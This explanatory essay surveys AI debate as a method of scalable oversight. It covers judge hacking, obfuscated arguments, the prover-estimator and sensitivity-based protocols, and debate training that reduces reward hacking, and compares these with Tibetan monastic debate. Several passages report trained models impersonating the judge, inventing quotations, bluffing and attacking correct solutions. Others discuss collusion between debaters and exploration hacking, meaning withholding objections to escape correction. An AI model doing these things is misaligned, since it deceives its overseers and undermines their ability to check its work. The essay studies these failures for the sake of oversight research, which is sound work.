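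*dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats this as a difference between noise and systematic error. An overseer can correct for noise by asking the same kind of question enough times, but repetition does not help with a question that people consistently get wrong.

An AI debater can also look for such questions. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. This is judge hacking, winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. He proposes juries of people as a partial remedy, but warns that they help only when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, and that a jury with a shared bias can amplify the error.

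Juries are hard to test because jurors may make different mistakes on ordinary questions and still share a blind spot that a dishonest debater would exploit. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters fixed statements, so the debaters could not search for the claims most likely to fool a jury. Their results therefore measure how juries do on average, but not how they would do against a debater free to choose its claims.

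On average, voting by people looked promising. Carro and colleagues collected individual answers, then sorted the people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Without weighting, it rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent.

Most of this rise probably came from the debate rather than the voting. In a larger, overlapping set of participants, individuals were right 61.3 per cent of the time after reading a debate, so voting may have added only a few points. Weighting votes by confidence is sensible, because people who were at least 75 per cent confident after the debate were right 74 per cent of the time. But the consultancy group became more confident without becoming more accurate, so a debater that learned to make people feel certain could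 make wrong votes count for more.

Discussion did not make the human groups more accurate. People who talked over a debate for three to ten minutes were right 63.0 per cent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it.

Discussion sometimes worsened the judgments of language model panels. Carro and colleagues had copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judge debates in groups of three or seven, giving some a true belief about the topic and others a false one before they discussed it. Judges in the minority often gave in to the majority. In groups of three, a minority judge with the true belief abandoned the right answer 25.8 per cent of the time, while one with the false belief adopted the right answer 17.7 per cent of the time. In groups of seven, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 per cent. When the researchers required groups of three to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0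 per cent.

Panels of different models did better. In groups of seven, minority judges with the true belief gave up the right answer 11.1 per cent of the time, and those with the false belief adopted the right answer 27.8 per cent of the time. These judges also had different invented personalities, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone. Among the identical copies, those with a false belief may have followed their instructions more rigidly, so their results do not prove that false arguments are more persuasive.

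Even different models tend to share mistakes. According to *SLMJury* (2026), a jury of K judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is worth about K ÷ (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth about two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also found that a panel of nine language models was worth about two independent judges. In *SLMJury*, the best single judge was right 89.55 per cent of the time, and ten juries drawn from the five best judges were right about as often, between 88.8 and 89.6 per cent of the time.

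### Would looking for a contradiction be easier?

All these judges had to decide which answer was right, or whether a given answer was right. None had the courtyard audience's narrower task of spotting a contradiction, so any conclusion about how well they would do it is an inference.

The human judges in Carro and colleagues' study were only modestly accurate, but that is weak evidence of how well judges would do the narrower task of spotting contradictions. Carro and colleagues told each debater to keep to one consistent line of argument, so a judge looking only for contradictions would probably have found few and left most of the debates without a verdict. In a Tibetan debate, contradictions arise when a debater answers a challenger's questions, which these debaters did not have to do.

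The study by Liu and colleagues is more relevant. Padding and jargon should matter less to a judge who only has to compare two short statements than to one who has to weigh six speeches. But debaters could still use padding and jargon to argue about whether the statements conflict. Researchers could easily extend the experiment by asking a second group of people to look for contradictions in similar debates and measuring whether these still change their verdicts.

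The code and puzzle experiments are the closest match to monastic debate, because the critic could point to a particular fault and the judge could check it. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an account of that study, describes the hope as letting judges "falsify local claims as a proxy for global claims". A Tibetan challenger helps his audience in a similar way when he declares a contradiction. The successful pairings suggest that a weak judge can use such help well, as does the finding that one specific objection helped as much as a longer exchange.

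The unsuccessful pairings show that a judge may not check the code. In one programming problem, the critic pointed out that the proposed three-line program failed when the input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero and approved it with 99 per cent confidence. In another debate, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, rejected it because of a bug that the preceding line of code prevented.

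These cases do not show how reliably recent models detect contradictions, and none of the debate experiments measured it. Comparing two statements should be easier than tracing a program, particularly if the debaters must use fixed wording. It may not be much easier in ordinary prose, where a model has to notice when differently worded sentences conflict and when similar ones do not. A useful test would plant real contradictions in some transcripts and apparent ones (such as a company with an operating profit and a net loss) in others, and count missed contradictions and false alarms separately.

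Even a low rate of false alarms could matter if real contradictions are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 debates contain a real contradiction, and that a judge catches 95 per cent of these but also wrongly sees a contradiction in 5 per cent of the other debates. She will find about 48 real contradictions and about 48 false ones, so half the defenders she rules against were consistent.

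## Arguments too large to refute

In the coding debates, a critic could expose a faulty program by finding and naming one input on which it failed. But a long argument can contain a mistake that neither debater can find, even when both know it is there. Since 2020, computer scientists have been looking for debate rules that can handle such arguments. A protocol from October 2026 lets the critic defeat some of these arguments without finding the mistake.

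### Following one branch

The hope that debate could handle huge arguments comes from recursive debate, in which the debaters split a claim into parts, choose one part and split it again. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,026 primes below 1,048,576, which is one too many. The judge has no time to test a million numbers, so she asks Alice how many primes are in each half of the range. At least one answer must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way.

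After twenty rounds, only one number is left. Alice's claim about it is false, and the judge can test that number herself. In total, the judge has had to check twenty additions and whether one number is prime. Each extra round would double the range, so a hundred rounds could cover about 10³⁰ numbers.

Irving and colleagues prove that debate with a polynomial-time judge can settle a very large class of problems, called PSPACE. Such a judge is a program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Examples include counting primes and playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of moves.

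The judge can decide harder questions when the debaters take more turns. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If Alice may propose a solution, the judge can also decide questions whose solutions are easy to check. If Bob may reply, the judge can decide whether Alice has a move that works against every reply. When the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the judge can decide every question in PSPACE.

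The theorem assumes optimal play. Bob must always choose a half with a wrong count, so he has to know how many primes each half contains. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) warns against concluding from the theorem that a person could supervise any model that solves PSPACE problems. It argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning instead. Training may not find an optimal strategy even if one exists.

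### How little the judge has to read

If Bob can find the mistake, the judge has very little to do. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how many bits of a debate and its input she has to read. In their method, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob names one step he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob named, then Alice's result for that step and the two values it depends on.

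For a computation with a million steps, Bob needs 20 bits to give a location, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The judge therefore reads 23 bits in all. For a trillion steps, she would read 43.

No other method could save the judge much reading. Each bit she reads can send her to one of two places next, so with 19 readings she could look in only about 524,000 possible places. That is too few if the input has a million bits and any of them could change the answer. Choosing which bits to read at random would save her at most three bits.

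These numbers are in bits, but a step in an ordinary argument may take a paragraph to state and some expertise to judge, so human time may be a bigger obstacle than they suggest. The debaters in this model also have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much the judge would have to read if Bob could not find it.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

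*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that when people debated physics problems in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Researchers call a false argument obfuscated when it is split into so many hard steps that an opponent of equal ability cannot find the flaw.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime anyway. A number that is not prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the range up to the square root into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a prime factor.

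Nine of these claims are true and one is false, because the smaller of the two secret primes must be somewhere in the range. Bob knows this but can't tell which claim is false. If he could do so reliably in every round, he could factor the number. He can only guess, and if Alice has placed the boundaries well, he has about one chance in ten of being right. Once he guesses wrong, everything Alice says from then on is true. If he guesses right, she divides that interval into ten more. His chance of guessing right three rounds in a row is about one in a thousand, and it would take more than 300 rounds to narrow the intervals to single numbers.

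Alice does not know where the factor is either, so questioning her about what she knows would not reveal the flaw. She can make the argument without being any cleverer than Bob.

Bob's insistence that there is an error somewhere is not enough for the judge to rule against Alice, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long and correct proof. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that Alice says is sound, while Bob says it contains a mistake he cannot locate. If the judge checks a few steps, she will probably find nothing wrong in either argument.

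Barnes and Christiano do not think factoring would defeat debate. An honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof behind the primality test would be easy to find because the proof is short, whereas a factor of a huge number is hard to find. But they could build obfuscated arguments without such obvious signs for all the physics questions they were studying. The dishonest debater chooses a related claim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. He argues that this claim is true and that it supports his answer, then defends both points in the same way.

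Formal logic shows why this spreads the error so thinly. Suppose F is false and A has an even chance of being true. Alice claims "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, her first claim is wrong. If A is true, her second claim is wrong, because it leads from a truth to a falsehood. Exactly one of the two is wrong, but a debater who is unsure about A cannot tell which. After ten rounds of splitting, Alice has made 1,024 claims, and only one of them is false.

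Honest arguments in these debates were long too. Barnes and Christiano give two examples that each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure about one of the final claims to favour the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano think this is probably too much to ask. A physicist may also know from experience with many similar problems that an answer is right, but be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check.

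They concluded that a judge may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it has many flaws. Later protocols build on both possibilities.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out every step in a form that a person could judge. Bob goes through all the steps and points to one he thinks is wrong, and a person checks that step. For a legal contract, the person might need to read only a few sentences, however long the contract was.

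*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice follows a written plan and predicts, for each study, whether an expert would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob names a prediction he disputes, and an expert rules on that one. Bob can find predictions to dispute because each step is simple enough for him to check.

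The full argument can be too long to write out. Suppose Alice, a model, solves a problem in 1,000 steps, but each step would take another 1,000 to justify to a person. She would have to write out a million steps. With recursive debate she would need only about 2,000: her original 1,000, plus the 1,000 that justify the step Bob challenges. But Bob would have to choose that step before seeing any justifications, so Alice could again use claims that neither of them can check.

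The post suggests that Bob could test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she relies on. In the factoring case, he would multiply two primes he chose and give the product to a fresh copy of Alice. If the copy claimed that an interval containing one of those primes had no factors, he could prove it wrong. This works because a factoring problem is easy to make if you choose the answer first. For some other problems, inventing a question along with its answer is as hard as solving one, so Bob could not set such a test.

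### Making the critic estimate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, present a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. In the revised version that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, set out, a debate goes as follows:

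1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into smaller claims.
3. Bob estimates the probability of every combination of true and false among these claims. If his new estimates imply a different answer to the original question, Alice gains points for having predicted the direction of the change and loses points for having predicted the opposite.
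4. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with that claim and Bob's estimate for it.
5. When the rounds run out, a person judges the last claim. Alice gains or loses points according to whether Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she said.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and later rounds are worth more than earlier ones.

In the factoring example, Bob says there is no chance the number is prime. After Alice names her ten intervals, he says that exactly one of her ten claims is false and that each has a 10 per cent chance of being the false one. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. She can also pick an interval and say that his 90 per cent confidence in her claim about it is too low. She will be right nine times out of ten, but only by 10 percentage points, and the tenth time she will be wrong by 90. On average she gains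 nothing, even though Bob still has no idea where the factor is.

A dishonest Bob could try the same trick against a correct argument. Suppose the number is prime and Alice truthfully says that none of the ten intervals contains a factor. Bob can insist that one of them does and give each a 10 per cent chance. He is completely wrong about the number, but his estimate for each interval is off by only 10 percentage points. If he repeats the trick after the next split, each estimate will be off by only one point.

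To prevent this, the protocol requires honest Alice to use a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes only slightly when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. If she has none, she may lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a limit on the protocol's usefulness but not on its safety, because honest Bob can still defeat unstable false arguments.

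Barnes replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving that the protocol does not solve the original examples of obfuscation. She had always wanted a way to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge who rejects everything that might be obfuscated also rejects many honest arguments, and Barnes pointed out that these include any proof that needs all its steps. Brown-Cohen and Irving had shown that stable arguments exist when a claim has enough independent evidence, but they left open how often this is true of real questions.

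The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also has practical weaknesses. It applies on average over many questions, so she might still get away with a lie on a particular one. The bound on how much computation Bob may need includes a factor that grows with the number of smaller claims and exceeds a billion for ten claims. The proof that a suitable Bob exists describes a procedure for building him, but nobody could run it because it requires the correct answers. Irving explained in the same discussion that Bob has to know roughly what Alice knows. If she were a much stronger model, she could follow arguments that he could not.

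### Rejecting fragile arguments

The first version of the protocol had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 revision. They published a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen in October. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or pick one of her smaller claims to pursue. He does not give probabilities.

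Their example is a claim that most published papers on a subject support a certain conclusion. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them are sound and support it. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so she misreported at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim. He does not need to have read any of them beforehand.

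If Alice instead says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, a single misreported paper would make the majority claim false, and Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The protocol therefore lets him object that the argument is too sensitive, and if he is right, Alice loses immediately.

Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity. For a majority vote, it is the number of papers Alice says are in favour, divided by the smallest number she must have misreported if the majority claim is false. This gives about 4 if she says 66 papers are in favour, and 50 if she says 50 are. For an argument that needs all its premises, it equals the number of premises. The debaters agree on a limit beforehand, and Bob can calculate whether Alice has exceeded it from her answers and the rule for combining them.

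If Alice is within the limit, Bob uses the same calculation to determine how often to choose each claim. Alice must then support the claim he picks with another set of smaller claims. They continue for a fixed number of rounds, and a person judges the last claim.

In a three-round debate, Alice's argument might rest on 99 papers, each paper on 99 pieces of evidence, and each piece of evidence on 99 observations. The table compares random checking with checking every observation.

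| | 66 of 99 in favour at each level | 50 of 99 in favour at each level |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest false reports behind a false majority | 17 | 1 |
| Chance that a random check finds one | about 1 in 4 | 1 in 50 |
| Debates needed, on average, to catch Alice | up to 4³ = 64 | up to 50³ = 125,000 |
| Observations in the whole argument | 99³ = 970,299 | 99³ = 970,299 |

If Alice's first answer is false, she has at least a 1 in 64 chance of losing each three-round debate in the first column, however she plays. Over 200 such debates, she has about a 96 per cent chance of losing at least once. A human judge rules only once per debate, so the judge would look at no more than 200 of the nearly one million observations. An honest Alice never loses if she can answer every smaller claim and has an argument within the limit.

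This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. It covers each question separately, and following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob also needs much less ability than in the original recursive debate, because he only has to understand how Alice's claims fit together.

Alice's argument about RSA-2048 would now fail if the limit were 4, because it depends on all ten of its claims. She could stay under the limit by splitting the range in two each round, which would give her argument a sensitivity of only 2. But she would need about a thousand rounds to reach numbers a person could check, and the protocol fixes the number of rounds in advance.

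Honest debaters whose arguments are fragile are again at a disadvantage. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support a conclusion, Alice would lose even though she is right that a majority support it. Many mathematical proofs would have the same problem. For those, the revised paper on prover-estimator debate suggests asking for a proof that a computer can check and keeping debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

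### What the guarantee assumes about the judge

Li and colleagues treat the judge's answers as correct by definition, but real judges make mistakes. Although the protocol can make the judge's task small, it still needs her to do it very reliably, because it repeats the debate many times and condemns Alice for a single loss. If the judge is wrong 1 per cent of the time, an honest Alice has about an 87 per cent chance of losing at least one of 200 debates. The developer could instead count how often Alice loses. But in the three-round example, a dishonest Alice might lose only about 2.5 per cent of debates, compared with 1 per cent for an honest one, so it would take many more than 200 debates to tell them apart.

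The protocol also treats human judgment as a black box: the debaters and the judge's program can question a person but cannot examine how she reaches her answers. Under this assumption, Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol could do much better. If each split in a three-round argument has a sensitivity of at least 4, being right 95 per cent of the time takes at least 58 human judgments, even when an honest Bob helps and the whole argument is visible.

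The number would be at least 112,500 if each split had a sensitivity of 50. So a cleverer rule for choosing which papers to check cannot solve the problem of fragile arguments in general. Some other proof methods get better results by looking inside the program that does the checking, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgment like computer code. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about the judge would help.

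Some robust arguments may not even need a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to a much weaker verifier. According to Li and colleagues, one version works when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong, which is a special case of low sensitivity. This version requires everyone to know the whole computation at the start, whereas Alice can make up her argument as she goes along.

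### Would the Tibetan rules help?

Barnes and Christiano had solved several other problems before they ran into obfuscated arguments, and their solutions resemble Tibetan rules. To stop debaters from being evasive, they made each one state definite claims and object to particular claims by the other. To settle what a question meant, they let debaters ask a person who could not see the debate. Tibetan defenders must also give definite replies, and they agree on their terms during the preparation.

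Ambiguous statements required a method that monasteries could not use. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the developer saves a copy of the debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it cannot reinterpret the statement to suit newer arguments. If its answers differ from what the debater now says, the opponent can show the judge the inconsistency. This holds a debater to its commitments more strictly than relying on a challenger's memory does.

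Even with these improvements, dishonest debaters could win with obfuscated arguments. This is indirect evidence that the Tibetan rules, which deal with many of the same tricks, would not stop such arguments either. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

The RSA-2048 debate suggests why. Under Tibetan rules, the challenger could ask about each of the ten intervals, and the defender would have to answer at once. But a consequence needs a reason, and the challenger has no reason to say that the fourth interval contains a factor rather than the seventh, so he has no consequence for the defender to accept or deny. Short consequences and forced replies make a flaw hard to protect only after the challenger has found it.

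The challenger may be able to win without locating the mistake, since he only has to show that the defender's commitments conflict. If the defender accepts that the primality test is reliable, he contradicts himself by maintaining that the number is prime, whichever interval contains the factor. This works because the challenger has a short, independent argument against the thesis. In the physics debates, the honest side's argument was often long as well. A dishonest defender could deny one of its premises, and the judge would again have two long arguments, each with an alleged mistake that she could not find.

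Tibetan arguments are also fragile in the sense that Li and colleagues measure. A pervasion allows no exceptions, so a conclusion drawn from ten premises usually needs all ten. This does little harm in a monastery, where arguments proceed in small steps and both monks know the texts. In an AI debate with thousands of unfamiliar steps, a dishonest debater would have many places to hide an error.

The Tibetan rule closest to Bob's sensitivity objection lets a defender reject a malformed question. Both let a debater object to how the other has set up the dispute without having to say which claim is false. But the Tibetan defender uses his objection against the challenger, whereas Bob acts as the challenger and uses his against the debater defending an answer.

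This is probably because a different side decides how to break up the subject in each kind of debate. A Tibetan challenger chooses the questions, so the defender needs protection from unfair ones. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, Alice chooses the smaller claims, so Bob needs protection from an argument designed to be unsearchable. An AI debate in which the challenger asks questions and the defender builds long arguments would need both objections.

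Bob's is easier to judge, because a program can calculate sensitivity, whereas somebody has to decide whether a question is ambiguous. But the program needs an agreed rule for combining the smaller claims, such as a majority vote, and ordinary arguments rarely come with one. The Tibetan preparation would be a good time for the debaters and the judge to settle the rule. They could decide how many of the 99 papers have to support the conclusion when they agree on what "supports the conclusion" means.

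## Training two copies of a model to oppose each other

The guarantees for long arguments hold only if both debaters play well. Developers have to train models to play well, and a model trained against a weak judge may learn to fool the judge instead. In August 2026 Google DeepMind published an experiment in which adding an opponent made training against a weak judge much steadier. But the opponent was a copy of the same model, so the method depends on the two copies continuing to work against each other.

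### Fooling the judge

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model attempts a task and a second model judges the attempt. Training then makes the first model more likely to do whatever the judge scored highly. Developers can use this method for tasks without an answer key, such as summarising long documents, and they don't have to pay people to read every summary. But an AI judge tends to repeat its mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. The model's reward then keeps rising while its work stops improving or gets worse.

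For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, DeepMind researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, where they could check the answers. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that did not change during training. On its own, the judge solved about 67 per cent of the problems set aside for testing. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the experiment the judge was grading a model that was better at mathematics than it was.

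The researchers compared three kinds of training. In the baseline, the model played Alice, who solved a problem, and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who read Alice's solution and critiqued it for the judge. The judge voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour and Bob's was the rest, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In the third version, an answer key replaced the judge, which gave a rough upper limit on what any judge could achieve.

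In the baseline, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, although the judge kept giving her higher scores. With debate, it peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that level. With the answer key, it reached 77.3 per cent. Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key.

The two-point gain is small and comes from only three baseline runs and four debate runs. The researchers calculated a 99.9 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the steadiness more important than the peak. A developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so does not know when to stop training.

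In the baseline, Alice learned crude tricks, such as adding comments to her solutions that were written as if by the judge or Bob. She did this about 90 per cent of the time by 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost always by 60 per cent. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Alice trained against Bob, she did not learn to impersonate anyone, though she still skipped steps and occasionally declared that a problem was flawed.

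Models may learn to hack so easily because one such trick can work on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the models' ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than their ability to solve them.

Two simpler remedies did worse than the baseline. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one. In the other, Alice had to write her solution as short numbered steps, which the researchers hoped would be easier for the judge to check. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell further. The researchers suspect that the formatting took effort away from the mathematics. Tibetan debaters also argue in small steps, but an opponent attacks those steps, and this result suggests that small steps offer little protection without an opponent.

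### Limiting what the critic can say

Bob could also hack the judge. In early experiments he wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge favoured for their length. He soon won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Training became stable once the researchers penalised Bob for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. At 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but Alice's accuracy was similar under all three limits. The researchers did not test limits above 150 words, so the point at which critiques become too long is unknown.

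In his short critiques, Bob often conceded early in training that Alice was right, but he rarely did so by the end. Some of his objections identified steps she had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles occasionally won him a few votes but seldom a majority. A Tibetan defender in trouble can also complain that a question is ambiguous, so it is encouraging that a judge with time to think mostly resisted such complaints.

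Bob's other tactics often fooled a less capable judge. The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. Bob then relied mainly on bluffing. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and wrote in bold type and capitals.

When Alice could give a rebuttal, the weakened judge started taking the mathematics into account again, and she became almost as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. This happened even though her rebuttals also used capitals and accused Bob of bad faith. With the normal judge, the rebuttal made no difference. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports the same result for untrained models. An extra turn seems to be worth adding mainly when the judge cannot check the critique on its own.

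A word limit restricts good objections as much as bad ones, and a subtle mistake may take 300 words to explain. The researchers also found that Bob could detect more than he could convey to the judge. He learned to recognise wrong solutions well when they used the answer key to train him, but improved only slowly when they trained him to convince the judge of the right verdict.

Tibetan rules restrict the form of an objection instead of its length. Bob could state his objection as a consequence: "It follows that the final answer is wrong, because line six divides by zero." The judge would know to look at line six, and Bob could have as much space as he needed to defend his reason. A program could also check any quotations against Alice's text, which would have caught the ones Bob invented. Nobody has compared this kind of limit with a word limit, but the DeepMind experiment would be easy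 to adapt for this.

### A critic who may lie

Like a Tibetan challenger, Bob has no thesis to defend. The DeepMind team accepts that he may also lie. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team compares him to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts are. After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer. On this view, Bob's honesty doesn't matter as long as he makes Alice's answers more accurate.

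This would be more convincing if Alice and Bob were separate models. They share weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the same model that learns to invent quotations as Bob later answers questions as Alice. The blog post warns that a model rewarded for bad behaviour in training may behave badly more generally, and gives this as the main reason to want accurate rewards. The same worry applies to rewarding Bob for lying. The experiment measured whether Alice's answers were correct, but not whether the model became less honest in other situations. Separate weights would remove this risk for Alice but double the memory that training needs.

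Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with smaller models and saw more of this problem. The answers became more accurate, but the critics learned to attack correct solutions so harshly that the judge rejected them more and more often. In longer debates, some critics first agreed that a solution looked correct and then condemned it in their final turn, when the other debater could no longer respond.

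The DeepMind researchers think the difference comes from how hard the problems were. The model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems before training, and the judge could already mark them well, so an honest critic would have had little to do. If 95 out of 100 solutions are correct, the critic can win only five debates by finding real mistakes, and must mislead the judge to win any others. DeepMind used harder problems, so Bob had more real mistakes to find. This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it by changing only the difficulty. DeepMind's limits on critiques may also have helped. Having the last word cannot explain the difference by itself, since Bob also had it in the main DeepMind experiment.

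The critics' late reversals suggest a change to the Tibetan division of roles. When an AI critic tells the judge that a solution is correct, the judge should be able to hold the critic to that statement. The protocol could let the critic withdraw it only by pointing to something new. The critic would still not need a solution of its own.

### Whether the critic has to keep learning

Training Bob alongside Alice is expensive, so developers would prefer to use a ready-made critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, found some evidence that this may be enough. Its researchers imitated training by generating up to fifty solutions to each problem and fifty critiques of each solution, and selecting the ones that did best with a weak judge. On programming problems, choosing the solution that the judge rated highest made the answers less accurate. Adding an ordinary critique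 of each solution fixed this, and using the strongest of ten critiques instead made almost no further difference.

DeepMind's preliminary experiments gave the opposite result. When outside models that did not learn took Bob's place, Alice did no better than without a critic. This is probably because Alice trained for much longer than Arcadia Alignment's selection could imitate. A critic that never changes has fixed weaknesses, just as the judge does, and Alice has time to find them. The Arcadia Alignment researchers say that a stronger critic may become useful only under more pressure than they applied. Their main analysis also used only 28 problems, too few to rule out a small benefit.

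A fixed critic may be good enough for choosing between a few finished answers, but using one in place of a trained opponent is risky during long training.

### What opposed rewards rule out

An opponent that keeps learning is useful only if it keeps trying to expose the other debater's errors. Debaters collude when they pursue a joint interest instead. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that simple debate assumes both debaters will "faithfully engage in an adversarial debate", and lists this as a limitation.

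Within a single debate, opposed rewards leave the debaters no reason to collude. Apart from penalties for writing too much or using the wrong format, Alice's and Bob's rewards always add up to one. Suppose Alice's answer is wrong, and Bob can cut her votes from eight to two by pointing out the mistake. If he keeps quiet, he earns nothing instead of 0.75. Alice cannot compensate him, because any reward he gains is reward she loses.

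DeepMind's training method also discourages Bob from keeping quiet about Alice's mistakes. The researchers took one of Alice's solutions, had the model write several critiques of it as Bob, and rewarded each critique according to the judge's votes. If only one critique exposed the mistake, training would reinforce that one. This is probably what the team means when it writes that training "locally precludes collusion". The model starts with no habit of colluding, and each training step favours winning critiques over those that withhold criticism.

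One of DeepMind's tests, which used the weakened judge, comes close to an attempt at collusion. The researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, which required him to defend Alice whenever she was wrong. At first Bob accepted solutions with obvious errors. But Alice gradually stopped following her instructions and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as in a normal debate. Bob kept inventing errors in her work, and the judge's verdicts were worse than usual. The researchers call this a mild test because a model told to mislead may stop more readily than one that has learned to mislead.

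### What opposed rewards leave open

Two copies of a model have the same weights, so they can make the same mistakes. If the model misunderstands a theorem, one copy, Alice, uses it wrongly and the other, Bob, sees nothing to object to. The judge would hear no objection, just as if they had colluded. Shared weights could also make deliberate collusion easier, since the copies may settle on the same plan without communicating.

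Training cannot reinforce an objection that Bob never makes. If none of his critiques mentions the mistake, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from comparing them. A model could withhold objections on purpose to keep a behaviour from changing, which researchers call exploration hacking. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers exploration hacking a major gap in its case for debate. The institute's argument that the debaters will be honest applies only once neither can do much better by changing its strategy, and debaters that hold back may appear to have reached that point when they have not.

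UK AISI suggests several ways to check, but considers none of them reliable yet. One is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back a better strategy.

Repeated debates can also give two models a reason to stay silent about each other's mistakes. Suppose two separate models, X and Y, debate on two days. X answers and Y criticises on the first day, and they swap roles on the second. Each gives a false answer and tries to get the judge to accept it. An answer gets two of the eight votes if the critic exposes the mistake, and all eight if the critic says nothing.

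| What the critics do | X's total reward | Y's total reward | False answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both expose the mistake | 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 | 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 | 0 |
| Both stay quiet | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |
| Y stays quiet, then X exposes the mistake | 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 1 |

Over two days, mutual silence neither raises nor lowers either model's total reward, so models that maximize only reward have no reason to agree to it. They do have a reason if they also give even slight weight to their false answers surviving. X could still break the agreement on the second day and earn 1.75. But if the two expect to meet again, Y can retaliate, which gives X a reason to stay silent.

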